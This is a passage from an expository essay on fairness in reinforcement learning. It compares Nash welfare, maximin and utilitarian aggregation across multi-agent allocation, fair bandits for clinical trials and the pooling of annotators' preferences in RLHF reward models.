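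Their second method, for maximin, is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Before each episode, an opposing algorithm chooses a weight for each person, and the agent learns from the weighted sum of their rewards. The opposing algorithm chooses weights to keep the agent's score low, so it moves weight towards whoever is doing badly. At weights of 0.4 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben, an item scores 1.2 whoever gets it, so the agent's reward doesn't favour either of them. No single set of weights would make the agent share items in the right proportions, but shifting weights can produce those proportions on average over many episodes.

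*FairDICE* uses the ex ante standard with a range of welfare functions. The replication study *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) explains that one number, α, selects the rule. Setting α to 0 gives the utilitarian sum, setting it to 1 gives Nash welfare, and the rule approaches maximin as α grows. In the earlier table about Jones, the rule that added square roots of welfare corresponds to α = ½, and the rule that added −1 divided by welfare corresponds to α = 2.

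Mandal and Gan also argue that designers should prefer Nash welfare to the alternatives. They set out four axioms: a change that helps somebody and harms nobody is an improvement, people's names don't matter, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and only the ratios between a person's totals under different policies count. Nash welfare is the only rule that satisfies all four, provided the agent always has at least four actions to choose from. This result depends mostly on the last axiom, which builds in the scale invariance that the town council's plans illustrated. The utilitarian sum satisfies only the other three.

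### What the alternatives cost

Under the ex post standard, there are efficient methods for maximising the sum of people's welfare but not, in general, for maximising Nash welfare, which is the product. Suppose twenty different items arrive one after another, and the agent gives each to Ana or to Ben. It can maximise the sum by making twenty separate decisions, giving each item to whoever values it more. But it has to consider the items together to maximise the product, and there are 1,048,576 ways to divide them.

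Fan and colleagues show that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. Computer scientists had already proved that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no efficient algorithm for dividing indivisible items can guarantee to come within a certain margin of the maximum Nash welfare. Any such division can be written as a task for a learning agent, where each situation is an item to give away and each action is a choice of recipient. The agent's task must therefore be at least as hard, even when nothing in it is random. Keeping running totals makes the reward easy to state, but the number of possible totals can double with every item.

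Fan and colleagues' own algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, keeps a separate estimate of each person's future reward. Before acting, the agent adds these estimates to what each person has already received and picks the action with the highest welfare. Suppose Ana already has 3, Ben has 0, and one day remains. Giving the item to Ana would lead to totals of (6, 0), and giving it to Ben would lead to (3, 2), so the agent gives it to Ben. The estimates always converge and the resulting policy is good, but Fan and colleagues do not claim that it is optimal.

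They tested Welfare Q-learning on a simulated taxi that could carry one passenger at a time on several routes, each with an unlimited supply of passengers. An episode lasted 10,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. For comparison, they searched for the fixed weights that gave the highest Nash welfare. The agent with those weights carried the most passengers in total but had the lowest Nash welfare of all the methods, because no weights made it serve every route. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and carried the second most passengers, but it learned more slowly as they added routes.

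In a second test, agents could collect gold, gems and swords. The agent with fixed weights neglected swords, but when the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent gathered a similar mixture before and after the change, as scale invariance predicts.

Learning to be fair also takes time when the agent doesn't know how the environment works. Mandal and Gan measure regret, the agent's total shortfall from the best fair policy over all its episodes. Their regret bound for maximin does not depend on the number of people, while the one for Nash welfare grows exponentially with it, and they prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Much of the growth arises because Nash welfare multiplies people's totals. In an episode of ten steps with rewards of at most 1, the product of five people's totals can reach 100,000, while the minimum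 cannot exceed 10. As a share of the highest possible score, the bound for Nash welfare is larger than the one for maximin only by a factor equal to the number of people.

Any method that keeps exact totals has trouble with long runs. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, discount past benefits by multiplying each person's running total by a factor below 1 before adding the latest benefit. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and no total can exceed ten times the largest benefit available in one step. With a factor of 0.99, losing half the weight takes about 69 steps, and the limit is a hundred times the largest one-step benefit.

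Their experiment had ten recipients and two items per step. Two of the recipients always got a benefit between 0.8 and 1 from an item, while the others' benefits varied between 0 and 1. The reward weighted the change in welfare of the running totals at 0.9 and the total benefit handed out at 0.1. Each agent trained for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every setting ten times.

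An agent with exact totals learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents with fading totals still learned to share in the long episodes. A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but maximin needed 0.99, because the minimum changes only when the worst-off recipient gets something, which gives the agent less to learn from. There may be a third option for maximin, since the agent needs to know only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off, and those gaps stay small as long as it shares evenly. Alamdari and colleagues used a record of this kind in one of their comparisons.

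Kumar and Yeoh also defend fading on moral grounds, since people tend to forgive old wrongs and care less about distant events. In their example, Alice alone receives benefits for ten steps before Bob joins. With exact totals, Bob would then get everything until he caught up, which might seem unfair to Alice. But if Bob had been there from the start and the agent had ignored him, fading would gradually erase what it owed him. That early loss would still count toward how well his life had gone, even if forgetting it made learning easier.

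The additive form of the return therefore makes a utilitarian sum easier to maximise than maximin or Nash welfare, but it doesn't require one. A designer can still use either alternative by adding a memory, using a different optimiser or accepting an approximate answer. The additive form also doesn't favour impartiality, since a reward that counts Ana five times as much as Ben is just as easy to maximise as one that counts them equally.

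## Sequences in which each step is a different person

The agents in the last examples served the same few people at every step, but a hospital that tests drugs often treats each patient only once. If a learning agent picks the drug for each patient, and its reward at step t is the benefit to patient t, then each term in its return is the benefit to a different person, so adding its reward over time also adds benefits across persons.

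### Patients as rounds

Researchers model this situation as a multi-armed bandit, a name that comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and plays one in each round. He learns about a machine only by playing it, so he has to try some that may turn out to be bad. This is a very simple form of reinforcement learning, because his choice in one round does not change his options in the next. The classic example, from 1933, is a clinical trial in which each round assigns a new patient to one of several drugs, which are the arms.

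Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with the same illness. An old drug cures 60 per cent of patients. A new drug cures either 90 per cent or 10 per cent, which seem equally likely. If every patient gets the old drug, the hospital can expect 60 cures. Suppose instead that the hospital gives the new drug to the first ten patients, learns from them how good it is, and then gives everybody else the better of the two drugs. The first ten each have a 50 per cent chance of a cure and the other ninety each have a 75 per cent chance, so the hospital can expect 5 + 67.5 = 72.5 cures.

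An agent that maximises its return will therefore experiment on the first ten patients. This lowers each of those patients' chance of being cured by 10 percentage points and raises each later patient's chance by 15. A gambler who tries a bad machine can play the good one afterwards, but the first ten patients don't benefit from what the hospital learns. A utilitarian accepts this because total welfare is higher, while Nozick would object that nobody compensates the ten.

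### Average regret and Nash regret

Bandit researchers judge an algorithm by its regret, here measured against always choosing the best arm. Let μ* be the average benefit of the best drug. Let b₁ be the expected benefit to the first patient, taking into account the chance that the algorithm picks each drug for that patient, and so on up to b_T for the last of T patients. Then

average regret = μ* − (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T)/T.

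Because T is fixed, average regret is lowest when the patients' total benefit is highest, so this is a utilitarian standard. Barman and colleagues point out that the total can be high even if the algorithm tests drugs carelessly on the first patients. Another common measure, simple regret, looks only at the final choice and ignores the test subjects altogether. They propose replacing the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare with one patient per factor:

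Nash regret = μ* − (b₁ × b₂ × … × b_T)^(1/T).

Suppose there are four patients, the best drug is worth 0.9, and the hospital can choose between two plans.

| | Expected benefits | Mean | Geometric mean | Average regret | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Plan B | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Plan A has lower average regret, but plan B has lower Nash regret. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean and equals it only when every patient has the same expected benefit. Nash regret is therefore at least as large as average regret for any algorithm.

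An agent needs no running totals to maximise Nash welfare here, because each patient receives a benefit in only one round. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so maximising Nash welfare across patients means maximising a sum of logarithms, with one term per round. Barman and colleagues nevertheless warn against giving an ordinary bandit algorithm the logarithm of each observed benefit. If benefits lie between 0 and 1, their logarithms can be arbitrarily far below zero, which makes the algorithm's usual guarantees useless.

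### An algorithm in two phases

The algorithm that Barman and colleagues designed for Nash regret first picks at random among the k drugs for 16√(kT log T / log k) patients. Each of these patients has a 1/k chance of getting the best drug, so their expected benefit is at least μ*/k, which keeps every factor in the product well away from zero. If there are four drugs, a tenth of the patients are in this phase, and everyone afterwards gets the best drug, the geometric mean is at least 4^(−0.1), or 87 per cent, of μ*.

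After that, the algorithm gives each drug a score and picks the drug with the highest one. If n patients have had a drug and their average benefit is m, the score is

m + 4√(m log T / n).

The second term is a bonus for drugs the algorithm has not tried much, since a good drug may have had an unlucky start. The bonus also depends on m, so a drug that has hardly ever worked gets almost no bonus.

Barman and colleagues prove that the Nash regret is at most a constant times √(k log k log T / T). A refined version of their algorithm, which stops exploring once one drug has produced enough total benefit, removes the log k. No algorithm can guarantee an average regret below a constant times √(k/T), and Nash regret is never smaller than average regret, so the result is close to the best possible. In the long run, an algorithm can therefore do well by the geometric mean while losing almost none of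 the total benefit.

However, the long run is very long for a clinical trial. With four drugs and 10,000 patients, the formula for the first phase assigns drugs at random to about 8,250 of them. With a million patients, it does so for about 101,000, or a tenth. The average regret shrinks mainly because the early patients become a smaller share of the total. A larger total doesn't improve the prospects of anyone in the first phase.

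### Why the standard method fails

The standard bandit algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), has no random phase. It gives each drug a score of m + √(2 log T / n), where m is the drug's average success rate so far, n is the number of patients who have received it, and T is the total number of patients. The second term is a bonus that depends only on how often the algorithm has tried the drug. Barman and colleagues test UCB on two drugs, one that always works and one that works with probability (2e)^(−T), which is almost never.

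With 1,000 patients, a drug that has failed all ten times it was tried still has a UCB score of about 1.18. Once a few hundred patients have taken the perfect drug, its score falls below this, so the algorithm goes back to the useless drug. By the end, about a dozen patients have received the useless drug. The average benefit is about 0.99, which a utilitarian would consider excellent. But because the useless drug practically never works, nearly every run goes the same way, with the unlucky patients in the same places in the queue. Their expected benefits are so close to zero that the geometric mean across all T patients is at most 1/T, or 0.001. The Nash regret of UCB is therefore at least 1 − 1/T in this example, and it gets worse as the number of patients grows.

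This result depends on identifying each patient with a place in the queue. If the hospital assigned places by lottery, every patient would have an expected benefit of about 0.99 before the draw, so the geometric mean of those expectations would also be about 0.99, even though about a dozen people would still get a useless drug. In general, a random queue gives everyone the same expected benefit, which makes Nash regret equal to average regret. Nash regret is therefore a test of whether some places are worse than others, and a lottery for places can satisfy this test without changing how any drug is chosen.

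### Other means and other problems

Later work covers a range of welfare functions. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) raises each patient's expected benefit to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. *FairDICE* uses the same range of welfare functions, with p equal to 1 − α. The range runs from the ordinary mean at p = 1, through the geometric mean at p = 0, towards maximin as p falls further.

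Their algorithm explores at random and then switches to UCB. To rule out the example in which UCB fails, they assume that every drug has a minimum benefit, which shrinks as the number of patients, T, grows. They call this assumption mild because in the limit it requires only that benefits are positive. But with two drugs and a million patients, the minimum in their formula is greater than 1, the largest benefit their model allows, so the guarantee does not apply to any trial of that size.

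*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) removes this assumption. Its algorithm also explores first and then uses ordinary UCB, but it switches only once the results show that one drug has clearly done well. By then it has tried every drug often enough to rule out the very bad ones. The Nash regret is again close to the best possible. UCB therefore fails on Nash regret only when it is also used for the early exploration.

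The bounds that Sarkar and colleagues prove suggest that stricter fairness makes learning harder. When p is negative, their bound on regret grows exponentially as p falls. They call this "no free fairness", although they have not proved that a better algorithm is impossible. In the extreme case, where only the worst-off patient counts, some regret is unavoidable. Suppose one of two drugs is worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which. No method can guarantee the first patient an expected benefit above 0.5, so regret will be at least 0.5 in one of the two possible cases, however many patients come later.

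All these rules also need a zero point. Sarkar and colleagues allow for drugs that harm some patients, but they assume that no drug's average benefit is negative, because the geometric mean, unlike the ordinary mean, may not exist for negative numbers. They defend this assumption by noting that, before a trial begins, hospitals screen out drugs that are harmful on average.

Some problems have too many options to try each one. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (Sawarni, Pal and Barman, 2023) describes each option by a list of d features and assumes that its benefit is a weighted sum of them. Choosing uniformly at random can be very unfair to early patients. If only one option in a million is any good, each of these patients has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. The paper's algorithm instead chooses at random among a few options whose features average out to a central point.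 This guarantees an expected benefit of at least μ*/(d + 1), however many options there are. For an unlimited number of options, the paper's bound on Nash regret grows with d to the power 5/4. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) improves this to growth in proportion to d, which matches the known limit apart from logarithmic factors.

### Unfairness within one run

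Every guarantee so far concerns expected benefits. In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) objects that this hides unfairness within the actual run. Suppose two patients are each independently given a drug that is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1. Each has an expected benefit of 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expectations is 0.5, the same as if both were certain to get 0.5. But in half of all runs, one patient gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1.

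Ghosh takes the geometric mean within each run first and averages over runs afterwards. There are four equally likely runs. If both patients get the better drug, the geometric mean is 0.9, and if both get the worse one, it is 0.1. In each of the two mixed runs it is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The average is

(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.4.

This order of calculation never gives a higher figure than the other, so Ghosh's version of Nash regret is at least as large as the original.

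This table shows the difference between the measures more clearly by comparing several ways of assigning the same two drugs. The average expected benefit is 0.5 in every row.

| How the hospital assigns the drugs | Geometric mean of expected benefits | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| The first patient gets the better drug | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One coin decides who gets the better drug | 0.5 | 0.3 |
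| A separate coin for each patient | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One coin decides which drug both get | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Barman and colleagues' measure depends only on whether each patient has a fair chance, so it ranks the last three rows equally. Ghosh's measure takes account of fairness in the patients' outcomes but not in their chances, so it ranks tossing a coin for the better drug no higher than giving it to the first patient. Diamond objected to the same verdict in Harsanyi's theory. Ghosh's measure ranks highest the arrangement in which both patients share the same fate, although they then have a 50 per cent chance of both doing badly.

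Ghosh's main argument for looking within a run is that a clinical trial happens only once. Each patient gets one treatment, and there are no parallel trials over which good and bad luck could average out. This is a good reason to care about the results of the actual trial, but it doesn't justify ignoring people's prospects, since a patient may also have only one chance to take part in a fair draw. He also argues that the original measure is closer to an ordinary average than it looks, because taking logarithms turns it into one. This argument seems weaker, since the same step works within any single run, and his own proof relies on it.

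Barman and colleagues had already defined the measure that Ghosh uses, but set it aside because it does not assess each person's prospects separately. They also considered going further and using the benefits that patients actually experience, whereas their measure and Ghosh's both use the average benefit of each drug. Suppose a drug cures 90 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. If ten patients take it, Ghosh's formula records 0.9 for each of them. But there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten gets no benefit, which would make the geometric mean of the actual results zero. Barman and colleagues rejected this version because even the best possible choice of drugs would score very badly. Ghosh's measure therefore removes the luck in which drug a patient gets but still averages over how the patient responds.

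### Why no option may be worth zero

Ghosh proves one bound on the expected shortfall when the geometric mean is taken before the expectation, and another on the shortfall in a single run, which holds with a probability the designer chooses, such as 99 per cent. Both bounds shrink in proportion to √(k/T), apart from logarithmic factors, as do those for the original measure. His algorithm uses nearly the same scores as Barman and colleagues' but replaces the random phase with a strict rotation through the drugs. Random choice helped under the original measure because it gave everybody a chance of the best drug, but it does not protect anyone within a single run.

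Both guarantees assume that every drug has an average benefit above some positive minimum, which the algorithm does not need to know. Without this assumption, a single patient can reduce the score to 0. If 9,999 patients get a benefit of 1 and one gets a drug worth 0, the product is 0, and so is the geometric mean. Any algorithm that learns has to try unfamiliar drugs, so it risks giving someone the worthless one. Sawarni and colleagues had concluded from this that no useful guarantee was possible for such a measure in general. The original measure usually avoids the problem because it uses each patient's expected benefit, which is above zero if the patient might have received a better drug.

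The assumption hardly affects the size of the bounds, because the minimum enters only through its logarithm, in terms that shrink quickly. But it shows how oddly the geometric mean behaves close to zero. If the unlucky patient among 10,000 gets a benefit of 0.0001 instead of 0, the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 0.999. By this measure the trial goes from a total failure to nearly perfect, although the patient is practically no better off. An ordinary mean or a sum of square roots would barely change.

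Ghosh also ran simulations with 25 options and up to 10,000 rounds, repeated 200 times. Both kinds of regret fell as the number of rounds grew, and the gap between them narrowed. As he states the algorithm, however, it stops rotating through the options only when one of them has produced a total benefit of more than 3,780 log T, which is about 34,800 when T, the number of rounds, is 10,000. No option can produce more than 10,000 in that time, so the simulations presumably used a lower threshold. If the better of two drugs had an average benefit of 0.9 per patient, the stated threshold would require a trial of roughly 100,000 patients before the algorithm could start using the results to choose between them. The guarantees are therefore better suited to a website with millions of visitors than to the trials that motivate them.

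### One patient for a hundred weeks

The same algorithm could choose a weekly treatment for one patient with a chronic illness. If each week's treatment has no effect on later weeks, the mathematics does not change. The rewards 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.70 whether they describe four weeks of one patient's treatment or one treatment for each of four people.

For Ana, the 0.1 is a bad week in a good month, and she may have accepted it to find out which drug suits her. If her welfare adds up over time, the mean measures how well she did, and an agent that maximises it is acting prudently on her behalf. With four patients, one of them gets only the 0.1. An agent that maximises the mean is then following the utilitarian rule, and a critic who prefers the geometric mean is asking for fairness between people. The list of rewards does not show which case applies, and the agent can learn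 without that information.

The designer needs to know whether the rewards go to one person or to several, because a discount factor that is reasonable in one case may be unfair in the other. With a factor of 0.9, the tenth reward has 39 per cent of the weight of the first. The lower weight could reflect a real chance that Ana will stop treatment before the tenth week. In a queue of patients, however, it means a cure for the tenth person counts 39 per cent as much as a cure for the first, so a hospital that wanted to treat them impartially would have to set the factor to 1.

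## Averaging over people in the training of language models

A company that trains a language model to answer questions is in much the same position as the hospital, since each question may come from a different person. But the company has no simple measure of benefit like a cure. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question with no correct answer. For such cases, companies ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on their choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current AI alignment and reports that all the leading laboratories use it.

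### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF begins with a language model that can already write fluent text. Annotators, often crowd-workers, compare answers to the same prompt and say which is better. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that annotators commonly rank answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

The company then fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score r. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which says that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

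P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of

log P(preferred answer over rejected answer)

over all the comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, the single person who would best explain everybody's choices.

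Finally, the company trains the language model to maximise

J = average over prompts x of [E r(x, y) − λ × KL(x)].

Here y is the answer the model writes, and E r(x, y) is its expected score. KL(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could learn to write odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. Gölz and colleagues analyse a version with a fixed limit on the divergence and show that the two versions are equivalent.

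### Three sums in one procedure

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and each answer is an episode. In the usual arrangement, the reward model scores only the finished answer. If an answer has 200 tokens and a score of 0.8, its rewards are 199 zeros followed by 0.8, and the undiscounted return is 0.8. The sum over time therefore has one non-zero term. (A discount factor of 0.99 would cut that term to about 0.11, so it would favour short answers whenever scores are positive.)

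The penalty does add up over tokens, because the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. But these terms measure how much the model has changed, not anyone's welfare.

| What the sum runs over | Where it occurs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Within one answer | One score at the end, and a small penalty at each token |
| Prompts | Training of the language model | Expected scores, which it then averages |
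| Annotators' comparisons | Fitting of the reward model | Logarithms of the probabilities of their choices |

Only the step in the last row combines different people's preferences, and it does not add amounts of welfare. By the time the language model starts to learn, each answer has a single score with no record of who liked it. Lambert sees a conflict between the usual idea of a reward, which assumes a clearly defined goal, and this reduction of many people's desires to one function.

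### Users, annotators and everybody else

Users affect the training through their prompts, so if 90 of 100 training prompts come from Ana and 10 from Ben, an improvement in the answers to Ana's prompts counts nine times as much in J as the same improvement in the answers to Ben's. A utilitarian would object to this weighting unless Ana gained nine times as much as Ben in total.

Yet neither of them decides what counts as a good answer. The score for Ben's prompt predicts what annotators would choose, so if he likes brief answers and they like long ones, his prompts help to train a model that writes at length. Each comparison likewise adds one term to the fit, so an annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons contributes 100 times as many terms as one who makes ten. Gölz and colleagues set both problems aside by assuming that the annotators are a random sample of users and that each makes the same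 number of comparisons, which a company would have to arrange deliberately.

Suppose Ana asks a language model for a threatening letter to her tenant. The tenant neither wrote the prompt nor compared the answers, so his interests count only if annotators mark the letter down, perhaps because their instructions mention harmlessness. His interests then get whatever weight the annotators happen to give them, whereas a utilitarian total would include his welfare. The instructions also make it harder to treat an annotator's choice as evidence of her own welfare, since she may be reporting which answer fits the guidelines.

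### When a program checks the answer

For mathematics and programming, a designer can replace the reward model with a test. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes, and 0 otherwise. If a model passes the test on 870 of 1,000 problems, its average reward is 0.87.

This average is a success rate and does not measure anyone's welfare. A program that schedules operations for a hospital and one that helps a casino keep gamblers at the tables both receive a reward of 1. The training counts every problem equally, which makes it impartial between problems rather than between people. A designer could make the average track people's interests a little better by including more problems whose solutions help many people, but the reward would still not measure how much anyone gained.

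There is also no disagreement between annotators to resolve, so this case avoids the difficulty described next, which applies wherever the score depends on what people like.

### Seventy per cent against thirty

Suppose that 70 per cent of annotators would get 1 more unit of welfare from answer A than from answer B, and that the other 30 per cent would get 3 more from B. The average advantage of A is

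(0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2,

so a utilitarian chooses B. Now let each annotator choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with welfare in place of r. Members of the majority prefer A 73.1 per cent of the time, and members of the minority do so 4.7 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, A wins

(0.7 × 0.731) + (0.3 × 0.047) = 0.526

of the comparisons. To match this figure of 52.6 per cent, the reward model has to score A about 0.104 above B. If the language model at first gave the two answers equally often and λ is 0.05, training raises A's share to about 89 per cent.

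The error arises because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in welfare grows. The minority's preference is three times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing A only about twice as far from 50 per cent. Aouad and colleagues give a similar example in which the minority's preference grows without limit. If it did so in this example, A's share would still never fall below 51.2 per cent, because the majority alone supplies that much.

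Pooling would work if the curve were a straight line. Suppose each unit of welfare changed the chance of choosing A by 10 percentage points. The majority would choose A 60 per cent of the time and the minority 20 per cent. A's pooled share would be 48 per cent, so B would win. The logistic curve is nearly straight close to its middle, so pooling also works when everyone's preferences are weak. With differences of 0.1 and 0.3 in place of 1 and 3, A wins 49.5 per cent of the comparisons and the reward favours B.

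A better analysis of the same data would not always help. A second population in which everybody prefers A by 0.104 would also choose A 52.6 per cent of the time, but A is the better answer on average for that population. If each person compared the two answers only once, we could not tell the two populations apart from the data. We could if we asked the same people repeatedly, because some people in the first population would choose A about 73 per cent of the time and others about 5 per cent.

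Even then, the numbers would measure how consistently people choose. A careful annotator would appear to have stronger preferences than a hurried one, so treating consistency as strength of preference assumes an answer to Robbins's question about comparing people.

### A third answer can decide

With more than two answers, the pooled reward behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that usually gives each option points for every option ranked below it. Aouad and colleagues report a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) that standard reward fitting implements this rule. In reward fitting, an answer's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

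Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. For simplicity, assume they always choose according to their ranking. If annotators compare every pair equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. A would have scored highest if C had not been in the data.

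This is somewhat reasonable, because comparisons with C show that the minority considers A the worst of the three, which may mean they strongly dislike it. But rank is a crude measure of how strongly people feel. Unlike a utilitarian comparison of A with B, the result also depends on which other answers the annotators happened to see.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the cost of learning from comparisons with a ratio called distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves in the worst case. If the distortion is 2, users may get half of what they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the chance of preferring A to B is

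1/(1 + e^−β(u_A − u_B)),

where a larger β means that people choose what is better for them more reliably. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

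Reliable choices make the problem worse, because somebody who always picks the better answer makes the same choice whether she prefers it slightly or greatly. Occasional mistakes help show how strong a preference is, because people make more of them when they care less.

The proof uses a population in which about 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everybody else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With β at 5, any two answers each win half of the comparisons between them, so no method can identify the special answer from the comparisons. Yet its average utility is 0.2, and that of any other answer is 0.08.

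RLHF has more than the minimum distortion. Without a limit on divergence, its distortion is at least roughly β and may grow as fast as β². With the limit, it can grow exponentially, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a result by Oko and colleagues (2026) in which RLHF avoids this exponential growth. The distortion grows only in proportion to β if the designer caps the fitted rewards before training the language model and the compared answers come independently from the starting model.

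Nash learning from human feedback has no reward model. It searches for a mixture of answers that people would prefer at least half the time to the output of any rival mixture. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion matches the unavoidable minimum. With two answers, however, that mixture always gives the more popular one, so in the 70/30 case this method also chooses A. Its guarantee limits how bad the worst case can be but does not ensure that the answer with the highest average utility wins.

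### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the differences between compared texts follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the reward fitted by the standard method reflects a weighted average of people's utilities, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who picks A 73 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20, while someone who picks it 95 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.05. People with strong preferences therefore get less weight, and those who always make the same choice when shown the same pair of texts get almost none.

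Their remedy, the Sign Estimator, scores a reward function by how many of the annotators' choices it predicts correctly, regardless of the margin. If people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice in every pair agrees with average utility, and the method recovers the correct ranking. The 70/30 population is not symmetric, since its two groups lie 1.2 above and 2.8 below the average of −0.2, and the Sign Estimator picks A there too.

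A test of the Sign Estimator used 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real respondents' answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over another in 43,834 pairs from a public collection of helpfulness comparisons. The standard method disagreed with the twins' average utility on about 12 per cent of pairs, and the Sign Estimator on about 8 per cent, even though the twins did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. This is encouraging, but the twins' preferences came from a language model, and real users may differ in more lopsided ways.

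### Looking after each group

Some researchers reject the average as a target. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), cited by Gölz and colleagues, argue that RLHF may follow a majority and ignore a minority. Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the language model for whichever group has the lowest expected reward. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) instead minimise the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group with a smaller loss can still be far from the best result it could have had. They also describe work by Kim and colleagues (2026), who give each group's favourite answer a share proportional to the group's size.

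The table applies these ideas to the 70/30 case. The majority gets 1 from A, the minority gets 3 from B, and each person gets 0 from the answer that is worse for them. There is no limit on divergence.

| Aim | Answer given | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fitted reward | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Highest average utility | Always B | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Maximin | A 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
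| Proportional shares | A 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| A separate answer for each group | A to the majority, B to the minority | 1 | 3 | 1.60 |

Maximin protects the minority from getting nothing, but its result depends on each group's zero point, which comparisons do not determine. If we added 1 to both of the majority's figures, the maximin mixture would give A half the time instead of three quarters.

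Giving people separate answers works best because nobody has to give anything up. Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, uses what a service knows about its users to give different groups different mixtures of answers. The groups may overlap, so a user might belong to one by age and another by occupation. Their main theorem extends the best possible distortion bound to every group at once, with each group's distortion measured against the best single mixture for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite and the limit on divergence permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

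The first experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Averaged over repeated tests, the distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, which was better than Nash learning. The methods that served everybody the same mixture raised average welfare across the whole population but lowered it for several groups. A second experiment used a language model's ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue. The distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice, which did badly partly because two of the explanations were false.

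This approach works unusually well for coffee ratings because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. But when Ana asks for the letter to her tenant, giving her the answer she prefers doesn't settle the conflict between her interests and his.

### Exchange rates between lives

A trained model may also have to compare people when its answers are about them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The main experiments used 500 outcomes and 23 models.

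The models had to reply with "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times in each order, so that a model that habitually chose the first option would count as indifferent. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation, much as a reward is fitted to annotators' choices. They report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of its choices between pairs left out of the fitting. The figure for a program that chose at random was 50.3 per cent, so GPT-4o's replies followed a fairly consistent pattern.

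To compare lives, they used outcomes that each concerned a number N of people from some country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

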